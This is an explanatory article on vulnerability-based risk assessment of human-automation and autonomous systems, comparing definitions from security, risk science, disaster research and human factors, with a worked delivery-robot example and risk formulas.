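# Vulnerability-based risk assessment of human-automation and autonomous systems

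## Human-automation systems, autonomous systems and the basic terms of risk

Vulnerability-based risk assessment looks for the places where a system would fail under a fault, an attack, an unexpected event or a human error, and estimates how much harm would follow. When the system includes automation, the assessment covers weaknesses in the machine, in the people who supervise it and in the work that people and machine share. There is no single standard method by this name. The ideas come from risk science, computer security, disaster research and human factors (the study of how people work with equipment), which define "vulnerability" differently. Broadly, a vulnerability is a property of a system that makes harm more likely or worse once a hazard, a threat or a failure is present.

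A human-automation system consists of people and automated equipment that carry out a task together, such as a flight crew and its autopilot, and an assessor treats them as one system. An autonomous system selects and carries out actions for some period without a person deciding on each one. The same system is often both. For example, a driverless taxi picks its own path through traffic while people in a control room watch it and step in when it gets stuck.

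### From decision aid to machine that acts alone

The level of automation is how much of the sensing, deciding and acting people leave to the machine. At the lowest level, a decision aid such as a collision warning supplies information and a person makes the choice. *Understanding AI Risks in Transportation* (Yu, Hulse and Irshad, 2024), a white paper from the US Department of Transportation, divides the range into human operation, mixed automation (driver assistance, an aircraft autopilot) and full automation (driverless taxis, automated people movers). The hazards differ by level. Human operators tire and lose attention. Fully automated systems may outperform a person at a narrow task but tend to cope worse with unforeseen circumstances. Mixed systems have both sets of hazards, plus those that arise from the interaction between person and machine. Yu and colleagues point out that this need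 not raise the total risk, since the person and the machine may compensate for each other.

According to the *Body of Knowledge definitions* from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York, the word "autonomous" fits best when a machine works in an open environment, has very many options and must act under considerable uncertainty. A kettle that switches itself off makes a decision of sorts, but hardly anyone would call it autonomous.

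Numbered levels also hide how much attention a person still has to give. Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Proceedings of the 2nd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, describe an alternative by the ship researcher Ørnulf Rødseth, which sorts systems by how long the operator can be away:

- Operator exclusive: someone has to be at the controls all the time.
- Operator assisted: the operator may leave for a while, but has to judge how long the machine will cope.
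- Autonomous control: the machine calculates how long it can manage and alerts the operator early enough to retake control safely.
- Full autonomy: nobody attends.

The proceedings acknowledge that the scheme leaves out how the automation helps the person. The scheme also works poorly for large systems. A 40-day voyage from China to Europe involves managing a ship's navigation, stability, cargo and fire safety at once. Each may need a different level in each phase of the trip, so a single level for the whole ship gives an assessor very little information.

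Those proceedings come from IWASS, an invitation-only workshop for researchers, companies and regulators. The Norwegian University of Science and Technology and UCLA's B. John Garrick Institute for the Risk Sciences founded it in 2019.

### The people who remain

Most systems that their makers describe as autonomous still involve people. In June 2022, more than half a dozen robotaxis stopped in a San Francisco street and blocked traffic for a couple of hours, until employees moved them manually. That September, another robotaxi stopped on streetcar tracks and delayed 140 passengers for seven minutes before an employee reached it. Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023) recount both incidents in *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*. Neither directly injured anyone, but both occurred under conditions in which the operators had permission to run the vehicles,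 and both required employees to go to the scene.

Remote staff are now an ordinary part of driverless services. *Why every robotaxi needs a backseat driver*, in Future Transport News, covers a 2025 tutorial in which two University of Warwick researchers said that these services, including Waymo's, depend on remote human support. *Evolving Perspective of Safety, Reliability, and Security of Autonomous Systems* (Morozov, Grimstad and colleagues, 2025), a summary of the 2024 workshop, reports that operators at sea and in nuclear power are also moving towards remote supervision.

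*Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) describes the European Maritime Safety Agency's Risk-based Assessment Tool, a 19-step procedure for automated and remotely operated ships. The tool treats the remote operation centre as part of the system under assessment. An analyst who wants to count the centre as a safeguard has to consider the operators' response time and workload as well as the equipment.

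### The terms, with one accident as illustration

In March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car with an automated driving system struck and killed a pedestrian. According to Thieme and colleagues in the 2023 proceedings, the car detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but did not predict her path correctly and did not slow down. The design relied on the driver to take over, but the driver was looking at her phone.

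A hazard is a condition or source that can lead to harm. In the Tempe crash, it was a car moving at speed on a road that people cross. A threat is a hazard with intent, meaning someone or something that tries to exploit a vulnerability. There was no threat in the Tempe crash, but a person who feeds false signals to a car's sensors would be one. Exposure is how often, or to what extent, the system or the people around it encounter the hazard, such as the number of pedestrians who step out in front of the car per thousand kilometres. The consequence is the resulting harm, which assessors measure by its severity.

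A failure occurs when the system does not do what its specification requires within its stated limits. A failure mode is one way of failing. Failing to detect a pedestrian and detecting the pedestrian but predicting the wrong path are separate failure modes, and they need different remedies even if both end in the same collision.

Oversight is the ability of people to notice a failure and to stop or correct it in time. Timing is the most important part of this definition. Thieme and colleagues note in the 2021 proceedings that the Tempe car sounded its alert 0.2 seconds before impact. They compare this with a study by Eriksson and Stanton in which drivers took between 2 and 26 seconds to take over. Those handovers did not involve an emergency, so the figures don't transfer directly to a crash, but even the fastest took ten times as long as the alert allowed.

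The operational design domain is the set of stated conditions, such as streets, weather and light, under which designers intend a system to work properly. To a bystander, a failure inside the domain can look the same as a departure from it. A robotaxi that stops on streetcar tracks in permitted conditions has failed inside its domain. A car whose cameras cannot see in heavy rain may have left its domain, and a highly automated one should recognise this and come to a safe stop. The experience of the San Francisco passengers shows that the stopping place matters.

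Residual risk is the risk that remains after the chosen safeguards are in place. In the York definitions and many others, risk is the product of severity and probability. Morozov and colleagues go back to Kaplan and Garrick's fuller 1981 formulation, which consists of three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? They also use two examples to distinguish safety from reliability. A car with an empty battery in a garage is safe but unreliable, while an industrial robot that works beside people without safety sensors may be reliable but dangerous.

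The usage of these terms varies enough to confuse readers who move between fields. In the theory of dependable computing, which Morozov and colleagues summarise, "threats" are faults, errors and failures, whether or not an attacker is involved. A fault is a defect, an error is the incorrect internal state it produces, and a failure is incorrect behaviour visible from outside the system. Yu and colleagues define a hazard as a condition in their glossary but as an event in their main text.

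### The steps of an assessment

Handbooks divide the work differently, but most versions fit five steps.

1. Set the scope. The assessors write down what the system is for, where its boundaries lie, under what conditions it will operate, and who has the authority to accept a risk.
2. Identify. They search for hazards, threats and failure modes, using past incidents, design documents, simulation and expert judgement.
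3. Analyse. For each one they trace causes and effects and estimate likelihood and severity.
4. Evaluate. They compare the result with the criteria from the first step and decide which risks are tolerable.
5. Treat. They change the design, the procedures, the training or the operational design domain, and then estimate the residual risk. A safeguard can itself fail, so this often sends them back to the second step.

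Teams tend to put too little work into defining the scope of a risk assessment. In *Some Challenges in the Design of Human-Automation Interaction for Safety-Critical Systems*, Feary and Roth criticize established processes for identifying risks without first stating objectives and constraints. They consider this the weakest point for automation, because a wrong description of the context can produce gross errors in every later estimate.

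Aviation provides a numerical example of risk analysis and evaluation. The US likelihood scale that Feary and Roth reproduce runs from "frequent", at least one occurrence per thousand operations or operating hours, to "extremely improbable", fewer than one per billion. Assessors place each risk on a grid that combines this scale with a severity scale, which runs from negligible effects to multiple deaths. Testing cannot directly measure a rate as low as one event in a billion hours, so assessors have to estimate it from a model of how the parts fail.

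The criteria are a matter of choice, and automation makes the choice harder. The 2023 proceedings raise the possibility that an autonomous fleet has fewer everyday accidents but a larger worst case, perhaps because one intrusion or one bad interaction between subsystems reaches many vehicles. Average losses would then fall while the potential for catastrophe grew. The criterion "as safe as the human-operated version" sounds reasonable, but it would not capture this change if safety were judged by average losses.

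Risk assessment mostly supports decisions about whether to deploy a system, what to redesign, which conditions to exclude, and where an extra operator would do more good than an extra sensor. It does not by itself show that the finished system behaves as the assessors assumed. Safety assurance addresses that, often through an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use.

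### What carries over from older methods

Older methods were developed for hardware, where engineers can count how often a relay or a pump breaks and expect similar parts to fail at about the same rate. The York definitions separate random failures, which statistical models can describe, from failures that stem from flaws in specification, design or manufacture. Statistical models describe learned components poorly, because a slightly different input can produce an entirely different output, and retraining changes the failure rate, so last year's tests may not describe this year's machine. Older methods are also a poor fit because harm often arises from the interaction between person and machine while most of the parts work. Feary and Roth cite Boeing's figures for 75 fatal accidents in the worldwide commercial jet fleet from 2003 to 2012, most of which involved no major component failure.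 Even when a part does fail, its failure may explain little of the accident. Near Amsterdam in 2009, a Boeing 737 crew knew that one of their two radar altimeters had failed but did not realise that its false readings were going to the automatic throttle, which cut thrust until the aircraft stalled. The throttle's status display used the same message for two different behaviours, one of which the crew expected.

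According to the 2023 proceedings, the foundations of risk assessment "will generally not differ much" for autonomous systems. Analysts can still identify hazards, build scenarios and estimate frequencies and consequences. Existing methods are a good starting point if their prompts for identifying hazards are updated. The participants also thought that people neglect usable data. For example, the nuclear industry has long experience of monitoring from control rooms, and much of it applies to remote supervision, with allowances for the difference in complexity.

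Other parts of existing risk assessment carry over poorly. Many methods for estimating human error suit simple, repetitive tasks, which are the tasks that automation takes over. Newer methods that model how operators think look more promising. The number of scenarios is a more basic concern. A learned system can fail in so many ways, some triggered by small changes in a scene, that analyzing them all may become practically impossible. The participants left open whether scenario-based analysis remains workable. Nuclear risk models also assume a plant in a fixed location, whereas many autonomous systems move.

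Specialists disagree about whether software failures can be treated as random. In the 2021 proceedings, some argue that a fault is either in the code or not, so assigning it a probability makes little sense. Others reply that whether the fault is triggered in operation depends on the surroundings, which an analyst can treat as chance, and that very complex software fails in ways that look random anyway. If they are right, some of the old statistics may be usable again.

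These proceedings report the informed opinions of 49 invited participants in 2021 and 30 in 2022. The participants did not measure how well the methods perform. Morozov and colleagues heard the complaint about human-error models again from several participants in 2024.

### An example: the delivery robot

An invented example helps in applying the terms. A company delivers groceries with small wheeled robots that travel on pavements at walking pace and cross roads. One remote operator monitors ten robots, and each robot makes about twenty road crossings in a shift. Its operational design domain covers the pavements and marked crossings of one city district, in daylight, without snow or ice. The robot normally decides when to cross without the operator. When its software cannot determine whether the road is clear, it waits at the kerb and sends the operator a request for help. The operator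 can look through its cameras, stop it, approve a crossing or steer it by hand.

The system has these parts:

- on the robot, the wheels, motors, brakes, battery, locked cargo box, cameras, distance sensors and satellite positioning;
- in its software, a learned detector for people and vehicles, a route planner and the rule for when to cross;
- elsewhere, the mobile data link, the operator's screens and controls, the alert system, the district map and the server that sends out software updates.

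The operator runs the system together with the shift supervisor, the technicians who repair robots and fetch stranded ones, the shop staff who load them, and the developers who train the detector and write the updates. Customers, pedestrians (including children, blind people and wheelchair users), cyclists, drivers and emergency crews also encounter the robots. Someone may also want to steal the groceries or take control of a robot.

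Possible harms include a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist, a fall over a stationary robot, a crash when a driver swerves to avoid one, a battery fire, theft of goods and the misuse of camera footage. A robot can also cause harm by blocking a dropped kerb and forcing a wheelchair user into the road.

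## What counts as a vulnerability

Specialists in security, risk science, disaster research and human factors would each draw up a different list of vulnerabilities for the delivery robot. The lists would overlap, but some vulnerabilities would appear on only one, and an assessor trained in a single field might not notice what their own list was missing.

### Security: a weakness that someone can exploit

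In computer security, a vulnerability is a weakness that lets an attacker do something the owner has forbidden. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability*, from a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, defines it as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. The cause can be a programming mistake, a design decision, an unexpected interaction between systems or a change in the surroundings. For example, if the delivery robot accepts steering commands from anyone who knows its serial number, a thief can drive it away even if all its code works as the developers intended.

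Official definitions of vulnerability differ on whether there has to be an attacker. The glossary entry *vulnerability*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists eighteen definitions, several of them nearly identical. Some require that a person could exploit the weakness to break a security policy. Others also include weaknesses that an event might trigger by accident. The shortest definition is "the inability to withstand adversity".

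### Risk science: what follows once something has happened

The risk researcher Terje Aven starts from the event. Aven (2010) defines risk as the combination of events (A), their consequences (C) and the uncertainty (U) about both. Vulnerability is what remains once an analyst assumes that a particular event has occurred:

vulnerability = (C, U | A)

The vertical bar means "given". In Aven's example of a virus, vulnerability is how ill a person might become if infected and how uncertain that is, regardless of the chance of infection. Someone already in poor health is highly vulnerable because they would probably die if infected. Robustness is the opposite of vulnerability.

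To describe a vulnerability, the analyst adds probabilities (P), which express a degree of belief, and the background knowledge (K) they are based on. The background knowledge can matter more than the probabilities. Aven cites a liquefied gas plant near Stavanger, where the estimated frequency of accidents with at least 100 deaths rose by a factor of 56 between the risk estimate made before the engineering studies and the one made after them.

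Yacov Haimes, a systems engineer, defines vulnerability differently in a 2011 article for The CIP Report, a newsletter on infrastructure protection. His definition is based on a system's states, the smallest set of variables that, together with the system's inputs, determines its future behavior. For the robot, these might include battery charge, brake wear and the number of help requests waiting for the operator. Vulnerability is how these states manifest when an attacker or a harmful event acts on the system. Because the states change, Haimes thinks one can't say how vulnerable a system is without specifying the event and the time. The robot can cope with a blocked route at ten in the morning, when its battery is full and the operator is idle, but it may not at five, when its battery is low and four requests are ahead of it in the queue.

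Aven (2011), in *On Some Recent Definitions and Analysis Frameworks for Risk, Vulnerability, and Resilience*, objects that this approach includes probability in the definition of risk but not in that of vulnerability. The objection is logically fair, but the two definitions have different uses. Assessors using Haimes's definition look for conditions that an engineer can measure and change, while those using Aven's have to state how sure they are about what would follow. The *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary* (Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2018) includes Aven's version, "risk conditional on the occurrence of a risk source/agent", among its accepted definitions. Aven led the committee that wrote the glossary, so this is not independent support for his definition.

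### Disaster research: susceptibility to harm

Disaster researchers look at who or what suffers most from a given hazard. UNDRR's *Vulnerability* (2017), part of the United Nations terminology on disaster risk, covers the physical, social, economic and environmental conditions that make people, communities, assets or systems more susceptible to a hazard's impacts. PreventionWeb, a website on disaster risk, adds that most experts consider the conditions that limit people's ability to cope as well as the direct impact. For example, a household with savings and somewhere else to sleep can cope with a flood better than a household with neither.

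The idea is easy to apply to machines in public places. For example, a stalled delivery robot is a minor obstacle to most adults but a danger to a wheelchair user.

### Human factors: a design that invites breakdown

Human-factors researchers look for vulnerability in the work that people and machines share. They consider a system vulnerable when its automation has a lot of authority, reveals little about what it is doing and is hard for people to redirect. Such a system can run for years without trouble, until the automation acts on a wrong model of the world and the people in charge cannot work out what is happening.

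Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in this way in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Software called MCAS used a single sensor to calculate whether the aircraft was pitching up too far, and lowered the nose if it was. When that sensor gave false readings, MCAS pushed the nose down, paused and pushed again. The pilots in the first crash did not know MCAS existed. The software responded to its input as its designers intended, so a search for software defects alone could have missed the danger.

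Cummings (2023), in *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications*, describes how such weaknesses get into a design when engineers overestimate what the machine can do. This leaves a "latent functionality gap", and people then have to step in unexpectedly, perhaps without the time or the means to do so. In her example, the Tempe crash, the designers chose not to alert the safety driver when the vision system had difficulty identifying an object, and they did not equip the car to detect a distracted driver.

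### Layers instead of labels

Road-safety policy has long used the term "vulnerable road user" for people without a protective shell, such as pedestrians and cyclists. Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that the driver of a partly automated car can be vulnerable too. Drivers remain legally and morally responsible for the car, but they often lack the information, training and control needed to manage its mistakes.

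The argument draws on the philosopher Florencia Luna's view that vulnerability is a set of layers that people gain and lose as their circumstances change. In Luna's example, a woman with an unwanted pregnancy has more layers of vulnerability in a country where abortion is a crime, and fewer if she has money or education. Labelling all women in her situation a "vulnerable group" would hide those differences.

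Mukherjee and colleagues interviewed 17 users of Tesla's Full Self-Driving between March and July 2024. The system steers and controls speed, but the driver has to supervise it constantly. The researchers sorted what they heard into three layers:

- The psychological layer covers trust, alertness and drivers' views of their own ability. One driver admitted to having fallen asleep on the highway for a few seconds.
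- The operational layer covers the work of supervising the car from moment to moment, including sudden takeovers. One participant compared it to having "almost 2 sets of drivers".
- The social layer covers training, official guidance, responsibility and what drivers learn from one another. Several participants had received no systematic instruction and relied on videos or other owners.

A factor in any layer can help or harm. Trust kept some drivers calm during a takeover but let others' attention drift. On this account, vulnerability is highest when factors from different layers combine badly, for instance when a comfortable but untrained driver experiences a manoeuvre the car has never made before. The same driver may be much less vulnerable an hour later on a familiar motorway.

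The study has a conceptual aim, but its evidence comes from 17 interviews, not from an experiment or crash measurements. The participants are not typical drivers, since most used the system for at least 90% of their driving and the researchers found them through social media, direct contact and referrals. The researchers first sorted the answers by trust, operation and social context, topics that followed the interview questions. The three layers match these topics, so different questions might have produced different layers. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that changing one aspect alone, such as training, will not help unless designers consider the others. This is plausible, but the interviews cannot establish it.

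### Hazard, fault, failure mode and exposure

A single road crossing shows how vulnerability differs from closely related terms. The robot waits at the kerb, facing the low afternoon sun, while a cyclist approaches.

The moving traffic is a hazard, and so is the robot once it rolls into the cyclist's path. The fault is that the detector's training images include few scenes with the sun behind the cyclist. The failure mode is that the detector reports a clear road when the road isn't clear. Exposure is how many times the robots cross in that direction at that hour. The vulnerabilities are the conditions that then make harm more likely or worse, such as the lack of a second sensor to check the first, an operator who receives no alert, or a robot so low that a cyclist notices it late.

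A fault need not be a vulnerability. A dead lamp inside the cargo box is a fault, but it could hardly harm anyone. A robot with no faults can still be vulnerable if its designers let it accept commands from strangers.

Definitions differ more on exposure. A glossary from CREDIBLE, a University of Bristol project, treats exposure as a precondition for vulnerability, so nobody can be vulnerable to an extreme event without being exposed to it. A climate definition in a collection published by Fraunhofer, the German research organisation, makes exposure part of vulnerability. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) treats the two as separate. In its example, a motorist can reduce the hazard by driving more slowly, exposure by choosing safer roads, and vulnerability by wearing a seatbelt.

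Keeping exposure separate from vulnerability is more practical because the two have different remedies. If the delivery company moves its robots away from a school, fewer children meet them, but a child who does meet one is no safer. The separation also prevents formulas that multiply exposure by vulnerability from counting exposure twice.

### Reliable but vulnerable

Reliability concerns how often a system does its job, and vulnerability concerns what happens when something goes wrong. Either can change without the other, as Aven's illustrative figures for the gas plant show. He puts the probability of a gas release at 0.005, so the plant contains its gas very reliably. If gas is released, it has a 30% chance of igniting at once, which kills nobody nearby in his model. If it doesn't ignite at once, it has a 20% chance of igniting later, causing either a fire that kills five people or an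 explosion that kills ten.

Multiplying 0.7 by 0.2 gives a 14% chance that a release kills five or ten people. Better pipes might halve the probability of a release, but the 14% would stay the same. To reduce it, the operators would have to change what happens after the gas escapes, for example by removing sources of ignition.

Engineers often express reliability in "nines". Hendrycks and Mazeika give the formula k = −log₁₀(1 − p), where p is the probability of success, so a success rate of 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. Suppose the delivery robot judges crossings correctly 99.99% of the time. An operator's ten robots make about 200 crossings in a shift, so one misjudges a crossing roughly once every 50 shifts. If nothing stops the robot when this happens, and half of these errors injure someone, there is one injury per 20,000 crossings.

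A cruder robot might misjudge one crossing in a hundred but edge out slowly and stop when anything comes near, so that only one error in a thousand injures anyone. It would cause one injury per 100,000 crossings, a fifth of the first robot's rate, though it makes a hundred times as many errors. It would also misjudge about two crossings every shift, and the company's customers and the drivers it held up might well prefer the first robot.

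High reliability can even increase vulnerability if it leads people to stop preparing for a failure. One of the Tesla drivers told Mukherjee and colleagues that at intersections the driver had been through "a hundred times", the car behaved the same way 98 times and then did something different "out of the blue". These numbers are the driver's impression and not a measured rate, but they illustrate the supervisor's problem, which is that 98 uneventful passes give little practice for the other two.

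### Four hard cases

The differences between the four senses are clearest when an assessor applies them to particular cases. Suppose the robot also reads temporary signs that close or divert a crossing.

| Case | Security | Risk science | Disaster research | Human factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone has doctored a road sign | Counts | Counts, given the misreading | Counts, mainly through who gets hurt | Counts if the operator gets no warning |
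| Glare hides a cyclist, with no attacker | Depends on the definition | Counts, given the glare | Counts, mainly through who gets hurt | Counts if the operator gets no warning |
| The operator has stopped watching | Counts if an attacker could take advantage | Counts, given a bad crossing | Barely counts | Central |
| A pedestrian cannot step aside | Does not count | Counts, but averages can hide it | Central | Rarely counts |

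A doctored road sign is a familiar security problem. Cummings cites a test in which a little tape on a speed limit sign made a Tesla go 85 mph instead of 35. She calls this kind of weakness "passive vulnerability" because the attacker alters the surroundings without touching the software. A security specialist might propose only a detector that resists such tricks. But the robot requests help only when its confidence is low, and a well-made fake keeps its confidence high, so the operator gets no request and has no reason to look. A human-factors specialist would be more likely to ask about the missing request.

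*Assessment of System-Level Cyber Attack Vulnerability for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Comert, Chowdhury and Nicol, 2020) applies Aven's definition, which comes from risk science, to cyber attacks on vehicles that exchange data. In its simulations of connected cars travelling as a group, falsifying even a small amount of speed data changed delays by up to about 50% on average. However, the paper's vulnerability score includes the probability that an attack occurs. Under Aven's definition, that probability is part of risk, and vulnerability is assessed given that the attack has happened. Including the probability in the score could make a badly protected system look secure merely because nobody has much reason to attack it.

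**Glare** causes the robot to make the same kind of mistake, but nobody intends it. Under a definition that requires someone to exploit the weakness, glare is not a security matter. NIST's definition of *threat source* is broader and includes a situation that might trigger a vulnerability by accident, which would cover glare from the sun. An assessor who used only the narrow definition could protect the robot against stickers but not against the glare that blinds it for an hour every clear afternoon.

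**The inattentive operator.** In risk science, the operator is a safeguard that may or may not work once a robot has begun an unsafe crossing. The analyst can then estimate the probability of a missed alarm, but this doesn't explain why the operator stopped watching. Human-factors researchers would examine the job, in which the operator oversees ten robots through long quiet periods with few requests for help. Experiments on monitoring, which belong with the analysis of shared work, provide evidence of how likely such lapses are. A security specialist might consider the operator's inattention only because a thief could exploit it. The operator hardly counts as vulnerable in the disaster sense, being in no danger, although the people near the robot have lost some of their protection.

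Suppose a robot stalls across a dropped kerb as a wheelchair user is leaving a marked crossing. There is no attacker, and the operator may have noticed at once. The risk-science definition can include the wheelchair user, but an estimate based on the average pedestrian will make the stalled robot look like a mere nuisance. Disaster researchers would ask from the start which people cannot get out of the way. However, labelling a person "vulnerable" can draw attention away from the robot blocking the kerb. Luna's layers help here because they tie vulnerability to circumstances. The same person is far less vulnerable where the pavement is wide or a passer-by can push the robot aside.

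### Is the term too broad?

"Vulnerability" may be too broad a term to be useful, since it applies to an open data link, a flood-prone district, a bored operator and a person in a wheelchair. The many competing definitions support this objection. Aven and colleagues write in the risk-analysis glossary that, given several failed attempts, agreement on one unified set of definitions for the field "is not realistic".

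The best reply is that all four senses are conditional on an event and concern what follows from it. Risk science states this condition in its definition. The US Department of Homeland Security's lexicon has a similar measure for attacks, the likelihood that an attack succeeds if someone attempts it, which IADC's *Vulnerability (degree)* reproduces. Disaster researchers ask who suffers if there is a flood. Human-factors researchers ask whether people can notice and correct an error if the automation makes one. Aven (2007) had already proposed a single framework for accidents and attacks.

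Keating (2017) quotes a definition of vulnerability as the inherent characteristics of a system, independent of the risk that any particular hazard occurs. Defining vulnerability conditional on an event likewise sets aside how likely that event is. The two approaches differ on whether one can speak of vulnerability without naming an event, and Haimes's argument about changing states is a good reason to think one cannot.

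The reply does not cover every definition, though. One entry in NIST's glossary defines a vulnerability as "a condition that enables a threat event to occur", which places it before the event. What counts as a vulnerability also depends on which event the assessor chooses. If the event is "low sun hits the camera", the detector's poor performance in glare is a vulnerability. If it is "the robot enters the road in front of a cyclist", that poor performance has already contributed to the event, and only weaknesses in later safeguards count. Two competent assessors could therefore examine the same robot and report different vulnerabilities because they chose different events.

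With the conditional form, the four fields ask the same question but can still answer it differently. The form makes the term precise only when the assessor names the event, the time, the harm and the people who might suffer it. For example, "Operator inattention: high vulnerability" is too vague to test, but a team can use a simulator to check the claim "If a robot enters the road wrongly in the last hour of a shift, the operator will usually fail to stop it in time."

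An assessment that requires a named event leaves out events that nobody has imagined. Aven uses a separate term, resilience, for the consequences of any event, including new types. He concedes that in practice analysts still have to limit which events they include.

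## Risk as a product of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and consequence

A vulnerability tied to a named event is only part of a risk. A company deciding whether to spend money on its delivery robot also needs to know how often the event happens and how much it could lose, and assessors commonly multiply these factors. Infrastructure security, AI research and risk science each split risk into factors differently. Their formulas look alike, but the same word can mean a probability in one and a physical condition in another.

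### Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

The best-known formula comes from the protection of infrastructure in the United States. FEMA's *Definition of Risk*, a training page from the federal disaster agency, defines risk as a function of a threat, the vulnerabilities to it and the consequences that could result. It adds that a widely used approach takes this function to be a product:

Risk = T × V × C

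CISA's *Risk Analysis and Management for Critical Asset Protection (RAMCAP)* describes one such method, a seven-step procedure from 2006 for infrastructure owners and operators.

*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) examines the formula Risk = T × V × C, in which threat, vulnerability and consequence have narrower meanings than elsewhere. Threat (T) is the probability of an attack rather than the attacker, vulnerability (V) is the probability that an attempted attack succeeds, and consequence (C) is the loss from a successful attack. Their product is the expected loss. Suppose thieves try to take a delivery robot six times a year, half the attempts succeed, and each stolen robot costs the company 2,000 euros. The expected loss is 6 × 0.5 × 2,000 = 6,000 euros a year.

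Different measures reduce each factor. The company can lower the threat (T) by making theft less attractive, for instance by having its robots carry nothing valuable after dark. Better locks, a loud alarm and software that rejects strangers' commands lower vulnerability (V). A tracker that helps staff recover a stolen robot lowers the consequence (C).

Analysts also use the formula for natural hazards. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) traces it to nineteenth-century flood forecasting on the Thames. In a modern flood assessment, T is how often the river reaches a given flow, V is the probability that the levee fails at the resulting water level, and C is the damage to property on the flood plain. When Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans, the surge rose over some levees, while others collapsed at water levels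 they were designed to withstand, because the soil under them was weaker than engineers had expected. Both kinds of failure count towards V, but someone who relied on the design documents would not have expected the collapses.

The review committee rated the department's flood, hurricane and earthquake models as near the state of the art, but noted that uncertainties of a factor of 3 to 10 or more are not unusual in mature risk assessments.

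### Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

Hendrycks and Mazeika divide risk differently in their guide for AI researchers:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

Hazard here means how severe and how common a source of danger is. Exposure has its usual meaning, and vulnerability is how susceptible people, property or systems are to damage. A chemical plant can reduce hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, exposure by locating far from towns, and vulnerability by giving workers protective clothing. A firm worried about leaks through its suppliers can choose more trustworthy suppliers, keep them out of rooms that hold sensitive data, or encrypt the data so a thief cannot read it. The formula has no separate term for consequence, whose size depends partly on hazard and partly on vulnerability.

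Hendrycks and Mazeika call the equation notional and write that "×" "merely indicates interaction", so they don't intend it for numerical calculation. It is still useful for showing that reducing one factor lowers risk more when the others are large. Encryption, for example, lowers risk a great deal if many suppliers can access the data, but hardly at all if none can.

An extended version of the formula divides the product by the ability to cope, which is the ability to withstand or recover from an accident. For the delivery robot, this would include a technician who can quickly fetch a stranded machine. Hendrycks and Mazeika add the term because people might have no ability to cope after losing control of a very capable AI system, and they conclude that the risk of a permanent catastrophe is limitless. This conclusion is useful as a warning, but the formula does not support it. Division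 by zero is undefined, and treating the result as infinite would assign the same risk to every irreversible disaster, however unlikely.

Disaster researchers often count the ability to cope as part of vulnerability. The National Research Council committee does too, and describes vulnerability as consisting at least of exposure, coping capability and longer-term adaptation. If an assessor scores vulnerability in this broad sense, dividing the score by coping or multiplying it by exposure would count that factor twice.

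Hendrycks and Mazeika use the formula to sort research on AI safety by the factor it reduces:

| Line of research | What it does | Factor it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Helps systems withstand attackers, unusual situations and rare extreme events | Vulnerability |
| Monitoring | Identifies hazards such as malicious use or hidden functions in a model | Exposure |
| Alignment | Makes the AI systems themselves less hazardous | Hazard |
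| Systemic safety | Reduces risks from the wider setting, such as malicious applications and poor collective judgement | All of them |

Robustness is therefore the only line of research that they assign to vulnerability alone, though systemic safety also contributes.

Monitoring can reduce either exposure or vulnerability, depending on when it works. One of their examples is anomaly detection, software that flags unusual inputs or behaviour, which they say reduces an operator's exposure to hazards. If such software detects the low sun and keeps the delivery robot at the kerb, it reduces a cyclist's exposure. But if it raises the alarm once the robot is in the road, the cyclist is already exposed, and the alarm reduces vulnerability by improving the chance that someone stops the robot in time.

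### Aven's form: consequences and uncertainty, given an event

Aven's definition of vulnerability involves no multiplication. Comert and colleagues write it out in full as:

V = (C′, Q, K | A)

A is again the assumed event and K the background knowledge. C′ stands for the consequences the analyst has chosen to describe, such as injuries or delays, and Q for the measure of uncertainty about them, usually a set of probabilities. The commas separate items to report together, not quantities to multiply.

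Suppose event A is the robot entering the road in front of a cyclist. A lower speed or a padded front would make the consequences less severe. Tests on sunny afternoons would improve K and might narrow the uncertainty, but they would not change how dangerous the robot is, and they might reveal that injuries are more likely than the company thought. The company could use the results to decide which changes are worth paying for. Preventing the robot from entering the road would reduce the risk but not the vulnerability, as better pipes would at Aven's gas plant.

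Comert and colleagues also give a way to turn these ideas into a single score:

P(attack) × P(damage | attack) × E(impact | attack and damage)

E is an expected value, or long-run average. This is the threat formula with its conditions written out. The last term is the average impact of the attacks that do damage, which can differ greatly from an average estimated from all possible attacks.

### Day and night

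An invented example shows how large the difference can be. The delivery company starts running its robot at night as well as by day. Vulnerability here is the probability that an incident, such as a wrong crossing, causes harm. Loss is measured in arbitrary units. An incident is equally likely by day or by night.

| | Vulnerability | Loss if harm occurs | Expected loss per incident |
|---|---|---|---|
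| Day | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| Night | 0.9 | 100 | 90 |
| Simple average | 0.5 | 55 | 45.5 |

An assessor who averages each factor and then multiplies gets 0.5 × 55 = 27.5. The true expected loss is (1 + 90) / 2 = 45.5, about two-thirds higher. The inputs are correct, but the first figure is too low because averaging before multiplying discards the fact that high vulnerability and high losses occur together.

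The size of the gap follows from a standard rule:

average of (V × C) = (average V × average C) + covariance of V and C

The covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. At night, vulnerability is 0.4 above its average and the loss is 45 above its average. By day, both are below average by the same amounts. The product of the two deviations is 18 in each case, so the covariance is 18, which is the difference between the true figure of 45.5 and the 27.5 obtained by multiplying the averages. If the larger loss went with the lower vulnerability instead, the true figure would be (10 + 9) / 2 = 9.5. The product of the averages would still be 27.5, almost three times too high.

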